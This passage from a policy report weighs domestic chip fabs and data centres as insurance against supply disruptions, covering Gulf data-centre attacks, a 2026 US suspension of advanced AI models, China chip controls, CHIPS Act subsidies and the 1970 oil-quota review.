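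Having an American operator also made these sites more attractive targets. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. RUSI's analysts think Iran probably did not know whether these buildings handled military work. They think it also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life. An Iranian affairs specialist interviewed in The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) suggests that Gulf states might require separate civilian clouds with no link to American forces. This could remove one motive for an attack, but a government's own data centre would still be a target for anyone at war with that government.

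In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare AI capacity to air power, which depends on airfields that an enemy can find and bomb. They expect rivals to try to reduce each other's AI capacity as well as increase their own. If so, a country that concentrates its AI compute in a few large domestic sites gives its enemies more reason to attack those sites.

For the Gulf states, then, capacity abroad was safer. RUSI points to Ukraine, which kept expanding its online public services under Russian attack, and to Estonia's "data embassy", a store of state records in Luxembourg that Estonia controls. But keeping copies abroad exposes a country to its host's laws and to cloud companies' home governments. A government that fears both a war and a cloud shutdown therefore needs a working system at home and a copy in a friendly country, preferably on machines it controls.

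Backups also protect AI less completely than banking. A bank's records fit on a modest number of servers, which another region can usually provide. A country that lost a large AI data centre would need thousands of scarce chips at short notice and might not find anyone with that many to spare.

### How long buyers took to find a substitute

| Case | What buyers needed | Length of the worst disruption | Would more capacity at home have helped? |
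|---|---|---|---|
| Car chips, 2021 | Other chips, after new software and tests | Up to two years | Only if spare or reserved for carmakers |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Magnets from refineries and factories that did not exist yet | Two to three months | Yes, for refining and magnets; not for mining |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Rivals' parts, after tests | About five weeks | Yes, for packaging; not for wafers |
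| Helium, 2026 | The same gas from another country | More than eight months | A little, for buyers who could switch imports |
| Gulf data centres, 2026 | A copy of systems and data elsewhere | About a day with a backup, permanent for some data without one | No; copies abroad helped |

An input's price did not predict the damage in any of these cases. Nexperia's parts cost a few cents, yet a five-week ban stopped car factories, while losing about 30% of the world's helium for eight months did little visible harm to chipmaking. The main difference was how quickly buyers could switch to a substitute. Fabs can use American helium as soon as it arrives, whereas carmakers must test a replacement chip before fitting it. Chatham House similarly distinguishes chips from fuels such as oil and gas, which are easier to stockpile and replace.

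The share of loss that a domestic fab would avoid depends partly on whether it already makes the customer's chip. Each fab process has its own design rules, so moving an advanced chip from TSMC to another manufacturer usually takes a year or more of redesign and testing. A TSMC fab in Arizona that already makes the chip could help in the first months of a blockade, while a rival's fab of the same size might help only in the second year, unless the customer had already paid for a version designed for the rival's process.

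The cases also suggest that the length of a disruption depends on its cause. China eased both of its 2025 restrictions within about three months, when it had something to gain from a settlement. Physical damage lasted much longer. Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain region after six months, and part of Qatar's gas capacity may be offline for years. A one-year scenario is probably longer than most embargoes would last, but it could be too short for a war that destroys fabs.

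Shortening the simulated blockade of Taiwan from a year to three months roughly tripled the break-even probability. A government buying a plant as protection against embargoes should therefore not value it using figures for a year-long blockade.

### Why these cases are a poor guide to losing Taiwan

All of these cases were far less severe than the loss of Taiwan would be. The 7.7 million vehicles that went unbuilt in 2021 were roughly a tenth of a normal year's production, whereas Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade would cut car output by 30%. In 2025 both sides wanted to keep trading, but China might not seek a deal within weeks if it had decided to blockade Taiwan.

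Newspapers seldom report a disruption if the company switches suppliers without losing a day's production, so the known cases probably exaggerate the harm that a typical interruption does. But they also leave out concessions that governments make under private threats.

The most important difference between these interruptions and a blockade of Taiwan is that another supplier could always provide more. When the United States, Germany and Japan asked for help in 2021, TSMC planned to raise its output of the small processors used in cars by about 60% in a single year. In a blockade, everyone would lose the supply from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

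## Case reports: countries denied American AI models and chips

In the earlier cases, buyers lost a part, a gas or a building. The United States has also withheld working AI technology, from China since 2022 and from its allies for 19 days in June 2026. For the allies, domestic capacity means data centres that could have run another model, while for China it mainly means chip production.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

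Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was then the most powerful AI model in the world, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), and it stayed on sale for three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more specialised Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

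Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trick had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the letter, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

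Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Washington had until then used export controls against chips but never against an AI model. Foreign customers therefore had little reason to expect the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026), a University of Surrey analysis, notes that using American software over the internet had generally not counted as an export. Companies that reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers. Some had to stop in the middle of a task, and most had no claim under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Chris McGuire, Schneider's guest, complained that Canadians had lost the models while loopholes still let the chips behind them reach China.

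On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards. It was unclear why officials had changed their minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The damage was probably modest. Older Claude models and rival American models still worked, so most users only had to switch to the next-best model. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A similar order against a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage.

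### What a national data centre would have changed

Fable 5 is a closed model, so a foreign government with thousands of idle chips in a national data centre would still have had no copy of it to run. If Anthropic had installed a copy on the government's machines, the licence requirement would probably have covered that copy too.

The data centre could have run an open-weight model instead. How good a substitute that would be depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

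| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Programs of its own choosing run by exploiting 41 browser flaws | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Simulated attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the full gap. The gap still matters for cyber defence, because defenders use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. It is probably smaller for everyday work. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes Chinese open-weight models as comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run.

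Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on linked systems of at least 64 AI chips, which few hospitals or ministries own. To run the model after downloading it, most governments would therefore need either a domestic data centre or a cloud company that would still serve them.

Whether such a fallback is worth its cost depends mainly on its other uses. Suppose a government spends $100 million on a small data centre that lasts four years. If the machines stand idle until an emergency, the insurance premium is effectively $25 million a year. At a 25% yearly chance of a withdrawal, within the 5–50% range estimated earlier, the data centre would have to prevent $100 million of damage each time to break even. That is about $5 million for each day of a 19-day outage, which is hard to believe for an outage that left other American models running. If ministries instead use the machines every day and pay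 5% more than they would abroad, the premium falls to about $1.2 million a year, and the data centre needs to prevent only $5 million of damage per outage.

### Which kinds of independence are within reach

Woodward and Rogoyski ask which parts of an AI system a state can afford to control, and conclude that only the United States and China can train models at the frontier. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. However, better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so it falls to an eighth after two years. A determined country can therefore build a model as good as last year's best, but the best models will have improved by then.

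They think a country that starts with almost nothing could afford the following. The last column adds a judgement about how each would have helped in June 2026.

| What a state can control | Cost, according to Woodward and Rogoyski | Use during the June withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps important work going on an open-weight model |
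| Data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest | Little |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | A better fallback, given somewhere to run it |
| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | A faster and safer switch |

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and rehearse the switch regularly, because a download site can close as easily as a cloud account. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing new ones. Neither government can remove a copy already stored on a ministry's own disks, although that copy will gradually become outdated.

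A national data centre may also bring less independence than its name suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects, about 70% of which had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. Even the United Kingdom, with its strong researchers and public supercomputers, cannot buy guaranteed access to American frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the country's remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic.

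Reiners agrees that the answer lies in diplomacy but thinks Europeans have exaggerated the danger. He thinks officials who had no tool except export controls issued the June order as a hasty reaction to the jailbreak. In his view, Washington could coerce its allies if it wanted to without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He argues that an American guarantee of access would calm European fears. The European Union's top digital official asked for a guarantee while in Washington to sign a supply-chain pact but did not get one.

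A guarantee might not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, which had kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis. They also expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked, though they acknowledge that the June 2026 episode is a single case. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise describes the episode as part of a wider shift towards ad hoc government control of AI.

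For domestic compute as insurance, Washington's motive matters mainly because it affects how long an outage lasts. Officials have strong reason to correct a mistake within weeks, as they did in June, but a government that cuts off an ally on purpose may not restore access until it gets what it wants.

### Four years of chip controls on China

China has had to plan for an embargo that the United States does not want to end quickly. But American rules have not tightened steadily.

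| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls begin on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| November 2023 | Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips even if they are located elsewhere |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system; in May the Trump administration says it will not enforce it |
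| January 2026 | Washington stops presuming that it will refuse sales of certain chips to China and considers each case |
| November 2026 | Data centres anywhere need a licence for chips that supply significant compute to Chinese companies |

The 2023 rule stayed in force throughout, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the January 2026 relaxation in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

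The November rule closes a large gap in the existing controls, under which Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips but could rent them in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the controls in this way. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies once a data centre, or a linked group of them, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly the output of 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, so even a modest data centre can exceed the limit. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American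 companies.

Rented compute matters a great deal to China. A *South China Morning Post* report, cited by the Russian site ServerNews, forecast that it would reach the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the rule. Because the rule requires a licence for the service but does not ban it, its effect depends on how many licences Washington grants.

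### What Huawei can supply

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot quickly replace the compute that China now rents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s, so replacing the rented compute would take more than a year of Huawei's entire output. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the difference at roughly 25-fold. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June, David Feith cited a lower estimate, that Huawei's output was only 1–2% of Nvidia's.

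Much of this supply is less domestic than it looks. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. For 2026, Epoch AI breaks production down by the source of the memory:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity.
- 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

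Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's compute output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's record so far therefore owes a good deal to what it bought before the restrictions took effect, and a sudden blockade would leave no time to build up such a stockpile.

The premium is also much higher than the 10% or 25% usually quoted for American chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys 3.4 times as much computing. The two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, however, so the premium could be close to zero for work limited by memory speed.

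Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how these limits affect data centres. It is one of the largest in China for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

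Land and electricity don't seem to be the obstacle. Builders began clearing the site in October 2023 and had the first AI building running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). But the chips use power inefficiently. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, while Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server, a 2022 design, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China can afford the extra electricity, but a country with expensive power and long waits for a grid connection could not copy this approach as easily.

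### Continued service, but a slower pace

China has enough Huawei chips to run AI services at scale. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its older 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to estimates that Cottier and Bye cite. Huawei also designed one version of its Ascend 950 for processing users' requests, which Epoch AI explains needs less memory speed than generating the answers. If China lost all its foreign chips, Chinese users would probably still have capable AI models, though perhaps with longer waits.

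Training new models is harder. An operator can answer users with small groups of chips that work separately, but training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together, and each one sits idle while waiting for data from the others. Slow memory and unreliable software therefore hurt training more. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years.

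Some Chinese companies have reportedly trained large models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 such chips. If these were Huawei's best chips of 2025, the cluster had about a thirtieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites a Chinese model from June 2026 that reportedly used only domestic chips and might match Mythos at cybersecurity. The government tests of Kimi K3 a month later are a reason to doubt that the June model matched Mythos, although Kimi K3 is a different model. Training on domestic chips is possible, but nobody has shown that it can produce models that keep up with the best American ones.

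DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips that would use about a gigawatt of power, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At the power use per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, a gigawatt would power more than 500,000 of these chips. Huawei will make only about 320,000 of them for all its customers in 2026.

In the break-even test, the share of loss avoided is probably high for existing services and much lower for frontier progress. China's experience is encouraging for a government that mainly wants to keep its hospitals and tax offices working, but not for one that wants to train the world's best models during an embargo, since even China, with its vast market and years of warning, has fallen behind in compute.

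### Whether the controls caused the investment

China is trying to bring nearly every part of the chip supply chain home "in the face of U.S.-led export controls", as Brookings puts it. Washington did not create this competitor, since Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, and would surely have kept subsidising fabs without them.

The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers, which a new chipmaker needs as much as subsidies. Nvidia still had 66% of China's market for AI chips in 2024, partly because it sold weaker versions that complied with the rules. By 2026 it was telling investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips there, Tom's Hardware reported. Companies that would once have bought from Nvidia now had to order from Huawei.

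Beijing's response after Washington relaxed the rules in January 2026 partly tests whether the controls were China's only reason for buying domestic chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Yet Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, while American rules required that the H200s stay inside China. Beijing was thus willing to give up compute to protect its own industry. It might not have done so without the earlier controls, which had shown it that Washington could stop the supply at any time.

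The controls also hold back China's chip industry. Chinese fabs cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Huawei is short of memory largely because foreign suppliers are not allowed to sell to it. The controls probably made China more determined to invest while reducing what each yuan of investment could produce.

### How much leverage Washington has left

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. American leverage has clearly shrunk for chips sold inside China, since a threat to withhold H200s means little when the Chinese government discourages companies from buying them.

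Rented compute gave Washington much stronger leverage, because China could not replace it quickly. Washington is using that leverage through the November rule. It can keep threatening to take the compute away if it grants licences for a year at a time, but not if it refuses most of them, because Chinese companies will then have already lost the compute.

American power over other countries depends on whether they can buy AI models and chips elsewhere. They mostly cannot buy chips from China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home, so a European government that lost access to Nvidia could not simply order from Huawei.

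Any country with enough chips can download a Chinese open-weight model, which narrows the gap between American AI and the next best choice and so limits what the US government can demand. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June withdrawal has already led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, adds that the order undercut the government's campaign to export American AI. Both judgements are plausible, but moving a bank's or a ministry's systems to another supplier is much harder than looking for one.

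The remote-use rule could also restore some of this American leverage, perhaps unintentionally. The open-weight models that a European ministry would fall back on come largely from Chinese developers, some of whom probably rent American chips abroad. If the rule slows these developers' work, the ministry's fallback will be further behind the American model it is meant to replace.

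## The policy record: how governments have decided and what they got

A government that subsidises fabs or data centres could publish its inputs to the break-even test on a single page: the chance of a disruption, the loss it would cause, the share of that loss avoided and the premium. One of the closest official attempts to do this concerned oil more than fifty years ago, and the president who ordered it set it aside.

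### The oil task force of 1970

In 1959 the United States imposed quotas on imported oil, for the stated reason that dependence on foreign oil threatened national security. For most of the country, the limit soon settled at about 12% of domestic production. In 1969 domestic oil sold for about $3.30 a barrel, roughly a dollar more than imports would have cost. President Nixon asked a cabinet task force under his labour secretary, George Shultz, to review the quotas.

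By Shultz's account, the task force began by publishing a long list of questions. Anyone could answer in writing, every answer went on public file, and people could challenge others' submissions in a second round. The task force received more than 10,000 pages.

The task force concluded that the worst danger was an oil cut-off arising from political tensions between Israel and its Arab neighbours. It modelled the loss of all Arab oil to every non-communist country, then added the loss of Iran's, and extended the crisis from one year to two and three. If the Western Hemisphere kept its own oil, it could manage without rationing. The other non-communist countries would run short even if everyone cut consumption by 10%. Shultz's account gives no yearly probability for any of these scenarios.

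The majority proposed replacing the quotas with a tariff, and riskier suppliers would face higher barriers. Canadian oil would eventually enter duty-free, Venezuelan oil would pay 20 cents a barrel less than oil from further away, and the Eastern Hemisphere, including the Middle East, could supply at most 10% of American demand.

Bergsten told Henry Kissinger in January 1970 that the change would save consumers "perhaps $5 billion annually" (*Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff*). That looks too high for the plan's first step, a price cut of about 10%, or 33 cents a barrel. Americans used about 5.4 billion barrels in 1970, so this cut would have saved them $1.8 billion. The 25% cut that Shultz eventually wanted would have saved them about $4.4 billion.

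Consumers' savings also differ from the premium, because much of what they overpaid went to American oil companies. Cicchetti and Gillen (1973), in *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program*, estimated that oil users overpaid by $7.4 billion in 1970, while the country's real loss was $3.5 billion. They assumed that half the loss came from producing oil that would have been cheaper to import, and half from uses people gave up because of the price. State limits on production and a shipping law explain part of the overpayment.

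If the premium was $3.5 billion a year and a serious cut-off came once every ten years, the quotas would have had to prevent $35 billion of damage each time, or over 3% of a year's national output. The task force had also estimated the cost of storing a year's worth of imports instead, at 40 to 73 cents a barrel in steel tanks or 19 to 45 cents in salt caverns. Cicchetti and Gillen calculated that even at a dollar a barrel, storage would cost less than $2 billion in 1975, while they expected the quotas to cost between $3.2 billion and $7.6 billion.

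The secretaries of state, defence and the treasury sided with Shultz. The secretaries of the interior and commerce and the chairman of the Federal Power Commission dissented. They argued in the State Department's *Minority Report* that if the domestic price fell to $2.50, the United States would be at the mercy of distant suppliers within ten years. They wanted to keep the quotas and raise them gradually.

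Nixon published the report in February 1970 and kept the quotas. His only explanation, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973), was that "reasonable men can and will differ" about the report's contents. Among other steps, he set up another committee and opened talks with Canada and Mexico (Flanigan, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs*, 1970). The government let in more oil as prices came under pressure and suspended the quotas in April 1973, six months before the Arab embargo began.

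The task force had correctly identified the cause of the embargo, but it was badly wrong about prices. It expected American oil to fall to about $2 a barrel over a decade, according to Knowledge Problem's *Energy Imports and Energy Security*, a blog post by a later reader of the report. The price of crude quadrupled instead. The dissenters were right that dependence would grow, but it grew under the quotas they had defended, because domestic production was close to its limit. Quotas also depleted domestic oil, a drawback that chip subsidies do not share. A barrel pumped in Texas in 1965 to keep out foreign oil was no longer available in 1973, whereas a fab that makes chips in normal years keeps its skills.

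In the 1990s, GAO, the US congressional watchdog, revisited the question. It estimated that cheap imported oil saved the economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year compared with domestic energy, while oil shocks cost an average of tens of billions a year. *U.S. import strategy* (Crow, 1997) summarized the finding as showing that relying on cheap foreign oil was not a bad policy. In terms of the break-even test, GAO found that p × L was smaller than c, so replacing all the imports would have failed the test even if m had been 100%.

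### The American chip subsidies

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department about $50 billion for semiconductors, on top of the tax credit for new fabs. The government justified it mainly on national security grounds, but officials had most of the figures for a similar calculation. A confidential McKinsey study, which they had encouraged, estimated that losing Taiwanese chips would cost the United States $2.5 trillion. If the chance of that loss was 2% a year, subsidies of $5 billion a year for ten years would have had to prevent a tenth of it to break even.

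This is only a rough guide, because the $50 billion included research money and left out the tax credit and the higher price of American chips. But officials could have used it to ask engineers whether the new plants could replace enough chips to prevent a tenth of the damage. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo instead set a target for market share, saying the plants would let the United States make a fifth of the world's advanced chips by 2030.

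Manufacturers were quick to promise plants but had much more trouble finding buyers for the chips. Mickle reports that TSMC committed more than $50 billion to a second and third fab in Arizona, Samsung pledged $45 billion for two in Texas, and Intel said it might invest as much as $100 billion in Ohio. TSMC had enough orders to justify three fabs but not the six it had planned. Intel and Samsung had no customer commitments for their new plants, and the industry doubted they could catch up with TSMC.

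Their grants depended partly on having customers, so the government cut the grants by a combined $2.3 billion. Requiring customers made sense for insurance as well as for the budget, because a fab without customers would have no tested designs to produce during a blockade.

President Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. His administration turned to pressure on companies:

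- In January 2025 Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, told TSMC that it could either invest in Intel and run its factories or build more of its own in America. TSMC promised another $100 billion within weeks, after Nvidia agreed to buy more chips from Arizona.
- In August 2025 Intel gave the government a 10% stake in exchange for $8.9 billion that the CHIPS Act programme had already promised it.
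- In September 2025 Lutnick told chip executives that companies should buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff.
- In January 2026 Taiwan reached an agreement that spares its chip companies some tariffs if they plan to produce in the United States.

Under the January agreement, Taiwanese companies promised $150 billion of additional investment, according to Mickle. Other accounts give a figure of $250 billion, which probably refers to the same deal and includes the $100 billion that TSMC had promised in 2025. TSMC agreed to buy land in Phoenix for at least five more plants.

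The Intel stake is harder to defend as insurance than the grants it replaced. Intel got its money without having to meet the original financial benchmarks, so taxpayers gained a share of any profits but lost a way to make sure Intel would build fabs that had customers. The stake may still have helped indirectly. Nvidia later invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple's engineers began evaluating Intel's factories. If Intel survives, the United States would also have a leading-edge manufacturer that does not depend on engineers in Taiwan.

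Tariff threats gave buyers a reason to order from domestic fabs, which subsidies had not done. TSMC's extra fabs came after Nvidia's commitment. But a tariff threat works only as long as companies believe it, and a new president may take office before a fab ordered in response opens.

### What Arizona could make by December 2026

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, at a ceremony attended by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su (AMD, 2026). *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026) links the project to a further $100 billion that TSMC promised in July. The table combines dates from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

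| Arizona fab | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In production and profitable |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Equipment due from late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres planned | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | – | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | – | Construction began in December 2026, no public production date |

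TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025, so the Arizona fab in production is two generations behind. For now, this matters less for AI than it sounds, because the Arizona fab makes Nvidia's GB300 processor, which was designed for a 4-nanometre process. But Nvidia's next processors need a 3-nanometre process, so a blockade in early 2027 would leave the United States able to fabricate only the older model.

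The fab also supplies 100 million chips a year to Apple alone, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip measures about a square centimetre, Apple's order takes roughly 180,000 wafers. The same wafers would yield about four million processors like the GB300, each of which uses two very large pieces of silicon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so one American fab might be able to fabricate a large part of what Nvidia sells. The estimate is too high if many of Apple's chips are small ones for watches.

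Almost none of those processors would be usable in a blockade. Saleem (2026) reported in July, in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, that the chips were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona, but in 2025 it expected production to start no earlier than early 2028.

Mickle cites a forecast by the industry association SEMI that the United States will spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030, enough to raise its capacity by half. It would still make only 10% of the world's chips, about the same share as in 2020, because Taiwan, China and others are building too.

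Market share is a poor measure of insurance, which depends on how much of its own needs a country can meet in a crisis. The flat share is still informative here, because if American demand for chips grows as fast as world production, a 50% increase in capacity covers the same fraction of demand as before. But the SEMI figure includes chips of every kind, so it doesn't show the change at the leading edge, where American production for outside customers has grown from almost nothing.

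### A favourable verdict and its weak points

The most favourable assessment comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually distrusts subsidies. In *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, Scissors (2025) calls the law "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment". Annual spending on the construction of computer and electronics factories rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion, and TSMC's Arizona fab now produces a proportion of working chips comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan. Scissors calls this proof of concept and would expand the programme, though with smaller sums than before.

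The construction figures can't show how much of the investment the subsidies caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the law, and demand for AI chips would have brought some new plants anyway. The figures also measure spending on buildings rather than the output of finished chips, which is what protects a country. Scissors recognizes the second problem and praises the Commerce Department for also supporting silicon wafers and packaging, which Congress had neglected.

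Scissors also warns that today's advanced chips will not be advanced in ten years, and that a programme that keeps paying its first recipients may end up protecting them from better competitors. He objects to the workforce-diversity goals that the Biden administration attached, which had no security rationale. He doubts that the approach would work in every industry, because it needs lasting domestic demand, experienced companies with money to invest, trained workers, land that firms can build on quickly, and technology that the country already has. Shipbuilding could be short of trained workers, for example, and raw materials production may not have suitable land.

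Scissors compares the law with doing nothing, so Hufbauer and Hogan's complaint that Congress never considered alternatives to domestic fabs remains unanswered. Scissors argues that the danger from China has grown, but does not estimate the probability of a disruption or the loss that the new fabs would prevent. The paper therefore makes a good case that subsidies can get fabs built, but does not show that these fabs were worth their price as insurance.

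### Europe, Britain and Japan

The European Union also set a market-share target. The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. The European Commission proposed the law without a formal impact assessment, citing urgency. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, said the EU was very unlikely to reach the target. The Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. The auditors also found that the Commission was responsible for only 5% of the €86 billion that it expected governments and companies to spend.

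With so few large projects, each cancellation matters. Germany had promised Intel about €10 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel dropped them in July 2025. A smaller fab that TSMC and three European companies are building in Dresden, with up to €5 billion of state aid, looks like much better insurance. It will make the older kinds of chips that carmakers use, whose loss would hurt Germany most in a blockade. The Chips Act also lets the Commission require subsidised fabs to put urgent orders first during an official shortage. The car-chip crisis of 2021 showed why a domestic fab may give little protection without such a rule.

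European spending on data centres has a less clear purpose. In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion of aid from seven countries for cloud technology, and in February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for a few very large AI data centres. It justified both on grounds of innovation and competitiveness as well as sovereignty. The EU's auditors had criticised the Commission's AI policy in 2024 for weak coordination with national governments and vague investment targets. The new data centres would protect users from a cloud shutdown only if their operators were subject to European courts.

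Britain has spent less and has been more explicit about the limits of what it can buy. Its 2023 semiconductor strategy offered up to £1 billion over a decade, mainly for design and research, and ruled out trying to build leading-edge fabs. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025, distinguishes sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates, from private data centres on British soil. It projects that the sovereign part will be the smallest. Most of that part would serve researchers, but it is also meant to keep critical services running during market disruptions.

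The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. A large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so Isambard-AI could run perhaps 85 copies, enough to provide a substantial emergency service to hospitals and ministries. Researchers use the machine every day, so keeping it available as insurance adds little cost. Its protection in a crisis would depend on whether officials had already decided whose work would stop and which models would run instead.

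Japan offered TSMC and its partners up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for two fabs in Kumamoto, the first of which makes older chips for carmakers and electronics companies. In return, the fabs must keep producing for at least ten years and raise output when chips are scarce.

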